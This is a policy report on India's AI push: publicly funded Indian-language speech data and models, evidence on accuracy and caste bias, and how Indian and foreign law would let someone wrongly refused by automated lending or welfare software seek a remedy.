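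In 2024, India's cabinet approved about ₹103.7 billion ($1.25 billion) for the IndiaAI Mission, to cover chips, start-ups and training courses as well as data. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the government had selected 20 proposals for language models. It had also granted 237 projects 9.3 million hours of processor time, an average of about 39,000 hours each.

In February 2026, Sarvam launched its models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Gnani.ai released a speech generator, and BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, presented new models. BharatGen covered nine languages in August 2025 and planned to cover all 22 scheduled Indian languages by June 2026, according to Lokmat Times' *BharatGen AI to support all 22 scheduled Indian languages by June 2026*.

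Chariot-1 followed in November. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes a language model and a speech generator that works in English and ten Indian languages. The company maps 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto a shared alphabet of 350 letters, so that the Hindi क and the Bengali ক, which both stand for "ka", could become the same letter. The model can then more easily apply what it learns from one language to another. Chariot reports a 5% to 8% improvement in Indian languages for the same computing power.

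It also reports up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than "OpenAI's GPT tokeniser". The figure is hard to interpret without knowing which tokeniser this refers to, because OpenAI's older and newer tokenisers differ widely on Indian text.

### Do foreign companies neglect Indian languages?

Josh Talks' *How Well Does Microsoft Speech-to-Text Understand Indian Speech?* (2026) reports that Microsoft's system supports eight of the 15 languages in the *Voice of India* benchmark. The seven unsupported languages include Telugu, Gujarati and Kannada, which each have tens of millions of speakers. But Javed and colleagues had tested a Microsoft system on those three languages two years earlier, so the gap may be specific to one product.

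Foreign companies also put money into the public programmes. Google supported Vaani, and Google employees co-wrote the Vaani paper. Microsoft created the open-source recording app that AI4Bharat adapted, and it is a major client of Karya, an Indian nonprofit that supplied some of Vaani's recordings.

Indian companies face much the same incentives as foreign ones, and any company that depends on revenue will probably start with the most widely spoken languages. Chariot's speech recogniser, announced in October, targets the ten most spoken Indian languages, according to a company press release carried by Odisha Diary as *Homegrown AI lab Chariot’s new speech model outperforms Google, ElevenLabs* (2026). These incentives strengthen the case for public data, since they make domestic companies less likely to cover smaller languages unprompted.

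### What money can buy

Public programmes have produced data that did not exist before. According to the Vaani paper, no earlier open collection of Indian speech covered more than 23 languages.

AI4Bharat faced obstacles besides money. It found that commercial agencies often had no local presence where languages such as Dogri, Manipuri and Santali are spoken, so it turned to universities, language foundations and social workers. Some participants' ages or genders were recorded incorrectly, in some cases because somebody had falsified them to meet the quotas. Some people also made recordings under several identities. The team added a short video to verify identity, which only female staff checked, and offered a live call to women who did not want to be filmed.

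Joshi, George and colleagues (2025), in *Recognizing Every Voice*, met similar barriers when they studied rural women who speak Bhojpuri. Social and cultural restrictions made large-scale recording difficult, so they proposed using 25 to 30 seconds of audio from each of about 100 women to generate artificial speech. This could help a model learn the women's voices, but 30 seconds of speech contains few of the words and expressions they use.

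One of Vaani's targets was an even spread of speakers between the ages of 20 and 70, but 61% were between 20 and 30, and fewer than 4% were over 60. Older people are a large part of the audience for voice services that deal with pensions and health.

The BBC reported in 2025 that the African Next Voices project had recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation. If the grant covered everything, each hour cost about $240. The project chose its languages in advance and averaged about 500 hours for each, whereas Vaani chose districts and ended up with 14,868 hours of Hindi, or 48% of its total, and only seven hours of Santali.

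Sampling by district has the advantage of capturing variation within a language. When the Vaani team trained separate models on Hindi from nine states, each tended to work better in nearby states than in distant ones. A programme could sample by district and also set a minimum number of hours of speech for each language.

### Do the models work better?

Domestic systems often perform well in speech recognition. Sarvam Audio led in most languages in *Voice of India*, though it still performed poorly on Bhojpuri and Maithili. The test is not fully independent, because AI4Bharat helped build it and a co-author of AI4Bharat's *IndicVoices* works at Sarvam.

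More data seems to help these two languages. SraVaani, the speech recogniser built in three stages, was trained on more than 1,000 hours of transcribed speech in each. Its average error rate in Maithili was 27.5%, compared with 44% to 50% for systems from Sarvam, AI4Bharat and Google. But its developers tested it partly on recordings from the collections used to train it, which probably lowered its measured error rate, and they acknowledge that independent tests could give different results.

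Josh Talks' August report provides better evidence. In it, a newer system, Indic Transcribe Core, made errors on 13.3% of words in Bhojpuri, compared with 20.9% for Sarvam in April. Its error rate in Bhojpuri was still almost four times its rate in Hindi.

Domestic systems lose their advantage in languages they were not built for. The SraVaani team also tested 32 languages and dialects that none of the three rivals officially supports. By the team's figures, Google's Gemini 3 Flash made fewer errors than Sarvam's system in 24 of them. Neither system was usable in most of the 32, and the test sets were small, with less than half an hour of speech in 23 of the languages.

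The same amount of data does not always give the same result. Vaani has about 50 transcribed hours each of Garo and Chakma, two languages of north-eastern India, but SraVaani's error rate was 9.5% in Garo and 51.2% in Chakma. Different spellings or scripts might account for some of the difference, and a funder would want to know whether they do before paying for more Chakma data.

### Do Indian models show less caste bias?

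*All About India's Indigenous AI LLM Models* (Madgula, 2026) explains that the IndiaAI Mission's backers hope training on Indian data will reduce bias. The evidence so far gives little support to this hope for caste bias. In *RupeeBias*, the test of salary advice described earlier, the Indian model Sarvam 105B gave answers that differed more between castes than those of Gemini, Claude or GPT, though the castes did not rank in a consistent order.

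However, Indian newspapers, films and matrimonial advertisements contain far more caste stereotypes than American text does. Training on Indian data could make a model better at recognising caste but, without further training, also more likely to stereotype by it. Researchers could test this by running *ImplicitBBQ* on Indian and foreign models of similar size, and on one model before and after it trains on more Indian text.

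### Scheduled languages and the rest

Most public programmes aim to cover the 22 scheduled languages, so other languages tend to have less transcribed speech. In the data that SraVaani's developers gathered from public sources, each of the 20 scheduled languages included has more than 100 hours. Of the 45 other languages and dialects, only English, Bhojpuri, Chhattisgarhi and Magahi have that much.

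The list is a poor guide to need. Sanskrit, which hardly anyone speaks as a first language, is among the languages with over 100 hours of speech. Bhili, a language of western and central India, had more than ten million speakers in the 2011 census but is not on the list, and Vaani has transcribed about ten minutes of it. Vaani barely recorded Santali, a tribal language that is on the list, but AI4Bharat had already transcribed about 90 hours of it by 2024.

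The Indian government has begun to address this with Adi Vaani, a platform that transcribes speech and translates between Hindi, English and tribal languages, starting with Santali, Bhili, Mundari and Gondi. The Press Information Bureau's explainer gives no accuracy figures for any of these languages. Bhashini's voice services cover only 22 languages, and Gondi is not one of them, so a Gondi speaker who cannot read may still have to use Hindi to reach a public service by voice.

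Starting with the scheduled languages is defensible because they cover nearly everyone by the census count, which includes Bhojpuri speakers under Hindi, and most have a standard written form, which makes transcription easier. But a funder that ranked languages by the number of speakers multiplied by the current error rate would put Bhojpuri and Bhili well ahead of Sanskrit.

### Who gets paid and who owns the recordings

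AI4Bharat paid its speakers the local wage for half a day's work. Vaani paid three companies for batches of recordings and rejected a whole batch if more than 10% of its audio broke the rules. The Vaani paper does not state what the speakers earned or whether they were still paid when a batch was rejected.

Karya, one of the three, has the most generous published terms. TIME reports that it pays at least $5 an hour and gives workers the proceeds when it resells their data. Average earnings are still small. Karya says that by July 2026 it had paid $4.42 million in wages and signed up over 200,000 workers. That averages at most $22 each, or about four and a half hours' work at the minimum rate.

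Bhashini also collects donated data through BhashaDaan ("language donation"). Under an agreement reported in IANS's *Govt to develop multilingual AI for citizen-centric governance, public service delivery* (2026), officials and citizens will be encouraged to contribute text, audio and video. Donated data is cheap to collect, but it tends to come from people with spare time, a good phone and some trust in the government, who may not be the people missing from existing datasets.

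Royalties are difficult to combine with open data. Vaani's licence lets anyone, including a foreign company, use the recordings commercially as long as they credit the source. This helps university labs and small companies that could not afford to collect 31,000 hours themselves. But because the recordings are free, there is no resale income to share with the speakers.

Researchers in South Africa have proposed a compromise, the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, under which users in developing countries get free access and others are expected to share the benefits with the communities that supplied the data. These terms would be hard to enforce because it is difficult to prove that a closed model was trained on a particular recording. Paying speakers more at the start is simpler and does not depend on tracing the data later.

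Paying speakers does not give them full control over their recordings. The Vaani team removes names and other personal details, but warns that criminals could use the recordings to clone voices. A speaker can later ask the project to delete a recording, but cannot ask the many people who may have downloaded it to do the same.

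## Laws, guidelines and the right to a remedy

Better data can reduce the number of people a system wrongly refuses, but anyone it still wrongly refuses needs a way to get the decision reversed. India has no AI statute, so people there must rely on the constitution, general laws and the rules of individual regulators.

### What India's Guidelines recommend

The government's main policy document is the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by a committee under Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Its members included Avinash Agarwal, the telecommunications official who co-wrote the papers behind India's fairness standard. One of the document's seven principles is that developers should design and test AI systems so that outcomes are fair and do not discriminate against anyone, including marginalised communities. Another, "Innovation over Restraint",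 gives responsible innovation priority over caution when all else is equal.

The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", because existing laws could address many of the risks. Regulators for finance, health, telecoms and other sectors would apply those laws to AI, and companies would adopt further safeguards voluntarily.

| Who | What the committee recommends |
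|---|---|
| Developers and companies using AI | Obey existing law, adopt voluntary fairness measures, publish reports on the risk of harm in India, offer a complaints channel, explore bias audits |
| Sector regulators | Enforce existing law, give priority to real harm and threats to livelihood, avoid compulsory approvals and licences unless necessary |
| AI Safety Institute | Test systems, draft standards and fairness metrics, promote bias-testing tools, explain how existing laws apply to AI |
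| AI Governance Group | Coordinate ministries and regulators, find gaps in the law |

The fairness principle has no test attached yet. The committee's action plan schedules common fairness standards for the medium term, after India has set up the new institutions and worked out how to classify risks. Until then, a lender can adopt the principle without comparing refusal rates between castes.

The committee was firmer about complaints, recommending that the government "mandate" complaints channels that are easy to find, work in several languages and respond within a reasonable time. But the Guidelines are not law, so a company has to offer such a channel only if another rule requires it. The committee also proposed a national database of AI incidents, to which companies could report failures without fear of penalties. The database could reveal a pattern of wrongful refusals, but it would not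 provide a remedy to people wrongly refused a loan or ration card.

The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government summary, acknowledges that voluntary frameworks lack legal force and that users often have no effective way to complain.

### Does the AI Safety Institute exist?

Official statements conflict on whether the institute has been established. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) announced in January that the government would set it up as a hub, with universities and companies taking on projects. In November the Guidelines called it "recently established", but the official summary of February 2026 lists it among the new institutions that the Guidelines recommend establishing. Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Safety Institute is dedicated mechanism for ethical, safe, and responsible deployment* (2026) reports that the prime minister described it that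 same week as a dedicated mechanism for responsible AI.

Later statements were more cautious. In July a minister told parliament that the institute "is being established" (ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026)). On 7 October Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, said that 13 projects on safe and trusted AI were in place and that the mission would add more once the institute was formally constituted (Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026)). A week earlier, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) had treated the institute as something India still lacked.

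These accounts are compatible if the institute is a funding programme that officials have named but not yet formally established. That is the best reading of its status as of October 2026.

Formally constituting the institute would not by itself give a refused applicant anywhere to appeal, because the committee wanted it to test and advise, and left enforcement to the sector regulators. But the institute could supply the fairness tests that regulators need. At the same event as Shrivastava, Mayank Vatsa of the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur complained that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. Indian researchers have built several tests for caste bias, including *FairI Tales* and *IndiCASA*, so the institute would have existing work on bias to build on.

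### The move towards a law

In December 2025 India's government told parliament that it did not need a unified AI law at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). Its position changed during 2026. In April, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that a newly formed official group on AI governance would argue for a unified legal framework. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. Two weeks later he said that AI's risks had crossed a threshold and that a law was now needed, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026).

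The consultation paper did not appear that month. *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported on 6 December that the ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced models.

A law might also do little about discrimination. The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) lists the minister's topics as safety, deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological disorders, skills and making sure no section of society is left behind. The last topic could include caste bias, but it could equally refer to training courses.

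### Equality against the state and against private firms

Someone wrongly refused by a government system has the stronger legal position. The constitution's guarantees of equality bind the state, and anyone can ask a High Court or the Supreme Court to enforce them. Since the *Nitisha* judgment of 2021, a claimant can also use a policy's effects to show discrimination, without proving a discriminatory motive. Courts can cancel a decision, order officials to reconsider it and, in serious cases, award compensation. In *Nilabati Behera* (1993), the Supreme Court compensated a mother whose son had died in police custody.

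The same guarantees mostly do not apply to private companies. Indian courts treat state-owned banks as part of the state, but in *Federal Bank v. Sagar Thomas* (2003) the Supreme Court held that a private bank cannot ordinarily be challenged in this way. Two people refused by banks that use identical software can therefore have different rights, depending on who owns each bank.

The one partial exception is Article 15(2) of the constitution, which forbids anyone, including a private owner, from barring people from shops, restaurants and hotels on grounds such as caste. In *Indian Medical Association v. Union of India* (2011), the Supreme Court read "shops" broadly enough to cover a private college. A lawyer could argue that a lending app is also a shop, but a court would have to extend the 2011 reasoning to agree.

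No general Indian statute forbids private employers, landlords and lenders from discriminating by caste. Separate laws protect disabled people, transgender people and people with HIV against some private discrimination. The Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act criminalises a list of acts, including public humiliation and economic boycott. A prosecutor would struggle to apply it to a model that nobody designed to harm Dalits. A 2016 private member's bill would have covered direct and indirect discrimination, but parliament never passed it.

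Under the Reserve Bank of India's fair practices code, which dates from 2003, banks must not discriminate by sex, caste or religion when they lend. The central bank could apply this rule to a biased lending model without waiting for an AI law. But the code does not require banks to compare refusal rates between castes, and a bank that holds no caste records can sincerely believe that it complies.

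### What the data protection law adds

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 applies to private companies as well as the state, but most of it is not yet in force. The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave organisations 18 months to prepare, so the main duties start in May 2027.

From then on, people will be able to see a summary of the data an organisation holds about them, have errors corrected and complain to a new Data Protection Board. Organisations will have to keep personal data complete, accurate and consistent if they are likely to use it to make a decision about someone. This would help a widow whom a database lists as dead, but it would do much less for a borrower whose postcode lowers her score even though her records are correct.

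The act does not give people a right to an explanation of an automated decision or to human review. Organisations that the government designates as especially significant must check that their algorithmic software is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. In context, those are probably the rights that the act itself creates, which do not include freedom from discrimination. The board can impose fines of up to ₹2.5 billion, but the money goes to the government, and the act provides no compensation for the person harmed.

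The act treats all personal data alike, whereas a 2019 draft would have classed caste and tribe, along with health and religion, as sensitive data requiring stricter safeguards. This leaves caste records less protected but makes a bias audit easier to arrange. A lender can ask a sample of customers for their caste with ordinary consent. An exemption for research and statistics may also cover the analysis, if nobody uses the answers to make decisions about individuals. The safeguards described earlier, such as keeping caste answers with an independent auditor, would then be voluntary for the lender.

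### Binding duties in other countries

The approaches in the committee's overview of foreign law range from voluntary guidance in Singapore and Japan to a full statute in the European Union. Several countries already bind companies through data protection laws, regardless of how those countries regulate AI.

| Place | Rule most relevant to bias | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias | Law since 2024, but the high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
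| Brazil | People can request a review of automated decisions | In force |
| Brazil, AI bill | Right to have discriminatory bias corrected, and to human review in high-risk cases | Passed by the Senate in December 2024, then sent to the Chamber of Deputies |
| China | Providers of generative AI must take steps to prevent discrimination | In force since August 2023 |
| Indonesia | People can object to fully automated decisions | Fully in force since October 2024 |
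| Nigeria | People can demand human intervention in fully automated decisions | In force since June 2023 |
| United States | Lenders must give reasons for a refusal | In force |
| Illinois | Employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect | In force since January 2026 |

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed duties on data. It classes systems that score borrowers, screen job applicants or decide on welfare as high-risk, and requires their training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and suited to the places and people the system will serve. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and the member states agreed that year to postpone them, largely because the technical standards were late.

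European data law normally restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, which makes bias hard to measure. The AI Act therefore lets developers of high-risk systems process such data to find and correct bias. They must show that synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough, limit who has access, and keep the data from other organisations. They must also record why they needed the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. India could adopt the same arrangement for caste, since it would give auditors the data they need without creating the permanent register that applicants fear.

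China has binding rules against some forms of algorithmic discrimination. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, region, sex, occupation and similar characteristics when they choose training data and design models. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 2022, forbid unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits. The government enforces both sets of rules, so their effect depends on which cases officials choose to pursue.

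Indonesia and Nigeria rely on their data protection laws. Nigeria's law offers more recourse, because it lets people put their case to a human and contest the outcome. Indonesia's law gives people a right to object, but the agency meant to enforce it did not exist when the law took full effect.

In the United States, federal policy has moved away from disparate impact, the legal doctrine most useful against biased software. Under this doctrine, a practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification can be unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases as low a priority as the law allows. In December the Justice Department withdrew its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal funds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees lenders, also moved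 to drop the doctrine from its lending rules. Workers can still sue employers over disparate impact, because Congress wrote that right into statute in 1991.

Some states have taken the opposite approach. Illinois forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect or to use postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it postponed the law's start. In a December 2025 order, the president criticised the law by name and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Colorado replaced its 2024 law in 2026 with a narrower one, due to start in January 2027, that concentrates on notice, explanation and human review.

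Few of these laws mention caste. In 2023 Seattle became the first American city to ban caste discrimination, but a Dalit claimant elsewhere usually has to argue that caste is a form of ancestry, ethnicity or religion.

### One refused applicant

Suppose a Dalit tailor in Patna applies for a personal loan of ₹50,000 through a private bank's app. She would repay it, but the bank's software refuses her within a minute.

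She first needs to know that software made the decision. Indian law does not generally require the bank to tell her. In the EU, a company that makes fully automated decisions with serious effects must tell the people affected. An American lender must notify applicants of a refusal within 30 days, but need not mention the software.

Under the Reserve Bank of India's code, a bank should give a rejected loan applicant the main reasons in writing, and "insufficient credit history" would probably be enough. American lenders must give specific reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2025, when it held that a person can demand an intelligible account of how an automated system actually used their data. In Brazil, a company can withhold its criteria as a trade secret, but the data protection authority may then audit the system for discrimination.

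Even a truthful explanation is unlikely to reveal caste bias. The tailor may learn that her thin credit file lowered her score, but she cannot tell from her own case whether the model rejects creditworthy Dalits more often than others. She would need results for thousands of applicants, which only the bank, a regulator or an auditor can obtain. Brazil's audit power is valuable because one person's complaint can lead to that wider check.

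She may then ask for a person to look at her application. India gives her no right to this. Nigeria and the EU give her that right if the decision was fully automated, and in China she could reject such a decision if it seriously affects her. Brazil's data law provides for a review, but in 2019 the president vetoed a clause requiring a human to carry it out, so the review could also be automated.

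A bank can get around all of these rights by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

If the bank won't reverse its refusal, the tailor can complain to its grievance officer and then to the Reserve Bank's ombudsman. But the ombudsman's scheme has long excluded disputes about a lender's commercial judgement, and the bank would describe its refusal as exactly that. A consumer court can award compensation for poor service, but she may not count as a consumer if she never paid the bank for a service. She is better off if an error in her credit file caused the refusal, because credit bureaus and lenders that take more than 30 days to resolve her complaint about the file owe her ₹100 for each further day.

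The table shows where her claim would probably fail if the same thing happened under each country's law.

| Place | Human review | Compensation | Where she is likely to get stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, private bank | No right | Uncertain | After the bank rejects her complaint |
| India, state-owned bank | No specific right | Possible, but rare | Proving the disparity in court |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Showing that the law covers caste |
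| Brazil | Review, perhaps by software | Yes | Getting the authority to audit the model |
| China | Can reject a fully automated decision | Yes, unless the company proves it was not at fault | Proving discrimination |
| Indonesia | Can object | Yes | Finding an agency to enforce the objection |
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | Showing that no employee took part |
| United States | No general right | Yes, with up to $10,000 in punitive damages | Proving intent as disparate-impact rules weaken |

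If a government office had refused her a ration card, she would have more remedies in law than a private borrower has. India's food law provides for a grievance officer in each district and a food commission in each state, and the Right to Information Act requires public bodies to give affected people reasons for their decisions. But Telangana had begun cancelling cards years before a Supreme Court case made it recheck them. A remedy for lost food needs to work within days, for example by restoring the ration until an official has visited the home.

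### The case for voluntary rules

Cost is the most familiar argument for voluntary rules. Suppose a bias audit costs ₹2 million, which is 0.02% of annual revenue for a bank that earns ₹10 billion but 10% for a start-up that earns ₹20 million. Requiring every company to run one could push small companies out and leave the market to large ones, whose errors affect more people. Regulators can reduce this problem by exempting low-risk uses or paying for shared test data, so the cost of audits is a reason to design the requirement carefully more than a reason to have none.

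A better argument is that India may lack the capacity to enforce a fairness law. The committee found that Indian officials and regulators often lack the technical knowledge to assess AI purchases or oversee how AI is used. If they had to enforce such a law next year, they might well accept any certificate a company showed them. New York City's weak enforcement of its audit law and the EU's late standards suggest that richer governments face the same difficulty.

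Supporters also say that voluntary codes can keep up with the technology. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems will start more than six years after that proposal. The committee expected voluntary measures to produce evidence for later binding rules. S. Krishnan, India's top IT official, has called for "a well-calibrated set of rules" that does not stifle innovation, according to Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026).

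India's record weakens the argument about speed. In February 2026, The New Indian Express reports, the government amended its IT rules to require platforms to remove AI-generated content within three hours of an order from a court or other authority. The Guidelines had recommended a mainly voluntary approach only three months earlier. The government can evidently bind companies quickly when it considers a harm urgent, but so far it has done this for deepfakes and not for discrimination.

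### The case for binding rules

Voluntary measures work best when the company that pays for a safeguard also benefits from it. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 creditworthy Dalit applicants a year and would have earned ₹1,500 from each. Each applicant instead borrows from a moneylender and pays ₹6,000 more in interest. Finding and fixing the problem would cost the lender ₹3 million and earn it only ₹1.5 million, so it has no financial reason to act. The correction is still worth making because it would save the applicants ₹6 million. The lender may also not know that it is losing good customers.

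The available evidence fits this reasoning. Only about a third of the AI-using firms in the Reserve Bank's survey said they tested for bias, and voluntary publication has so far given outsiders no way to compare how lenders treat different castes.

The committee hoped that reputation and peer pressure would fill the gap. It proposed rewarding careful companies with certificates, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under relaxed rules. These incentives could persuade a company that sells to cautious customers, but they are less likely to influence one whose wrongly refused applicants never find out what happened.

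Market pressure is weaker still when the state uses the system. A family that loses its ration card can't apply to a competing government, and the state saves money on every card it wrongly cancels. The state also writes the rules for its own conduct. The case for binding duties is therefore strongest in welfare, policing and other public services, although industry's objections mostly concern private companies.

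Binding law does not guarantee good behaviour. The Netherlands had data protection and equality laws throughout the period when its tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. One of the authority's risk-scoring systems took into account whether applicants were Dutch nationals. The laws did let the country's regulator fine the authority €2.75 million in 2021, but most of the compensation, at least €30,000 for each wronged family, came from a political settlement after a parliamentary inquiry.

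On balance, the evidence supports a few binding duties for decisions about credit, jobs and public benefits. The people affected should receive notice, a reason and access to an official or employee who can reverse the decision. These duties don't depend on which model a company uses, and a small company can meet them without advanced technical skills. Fairness metrics and test methods could stay voluntary until regulators have tried them. The committee similarly thinks that sensitive sectors such as health and finance may need extra safeguards and that some voluntary measures should later become compulsory.

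### Buying conditions and public registers

A government does not need an AI law to set conditions on the AI systems it buys. Vaishnaw said in October that India would draw up a panel of approved companies that could bid to supply government departments with AI systems. The New Indian Express does not report any fairness test for joining the panel.

Such a test would be useful but insufficient. A speech system could pass a national test in Hindi and still fail callers in north Bihar, so each department would need to test it on local speakers before paying in full. A contract could also require the supplier to:

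- report errors separately for each language and group
- let an independent auditor test the system and publish the results
- keep records of each decision for long enough to support an appeal
- correct serious disparities at its own expense.

When a department uses software to match records, it should keep control of the match threshold and see how many eligible people each setting would flag. In Telangana, if a clause had required independent testing, the tests could have revealed Samagra Vedika's false matches before the state cancelled anyone's ration card.

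Amsterdam and Canada have rules that other governments could copy. Amsterdam wrote standard contract terms that require suppliers to explain how their algorithms work and to allow audits, and these terms later became a basis for EU model clauses. Since 2020, Canada has required federal departments to assess the impact of an automated decision system before they use it and to publish the results. Departments must also tell people about the system, explain its decisions and say how to challenge them. A human must make the final choice in decisions with the greatest impact.

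Buying conditions apply only to systems that the government buys from outside, not to software that officials build themselves or to anything that private lenders and employers use. They also depend on officials being able to read a test report, and the committee doubted that many could.

A public register covers more systems. Under the EU's AI Act, developers will have to enter most high-risk systems in a public database, and public bodies will have to register the ones they use. A private bank does not have to register its use of a credit model, so the database is less useful to someone who has been refused a loan. China requires companies to file details of influential recommendation algorithms with the internet regulator, which publishes a list. The Dutch government opened a national register of public-sector algorithms in 2022, but initially let departments decide what to include.

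A register is most useful when its entries include results. For a food scheme, an entry could list the supplier, the databases used, the number of cards flagged, checked and restored in each district, and where people can appeal. A high share of restored cards would be a sign to officials that the software was flagging too many eligible families, even if few had complained. India could begin with its own systems, because the Right to Information Act already requires public bodies to publish the norms and instructions they use to make decisions.
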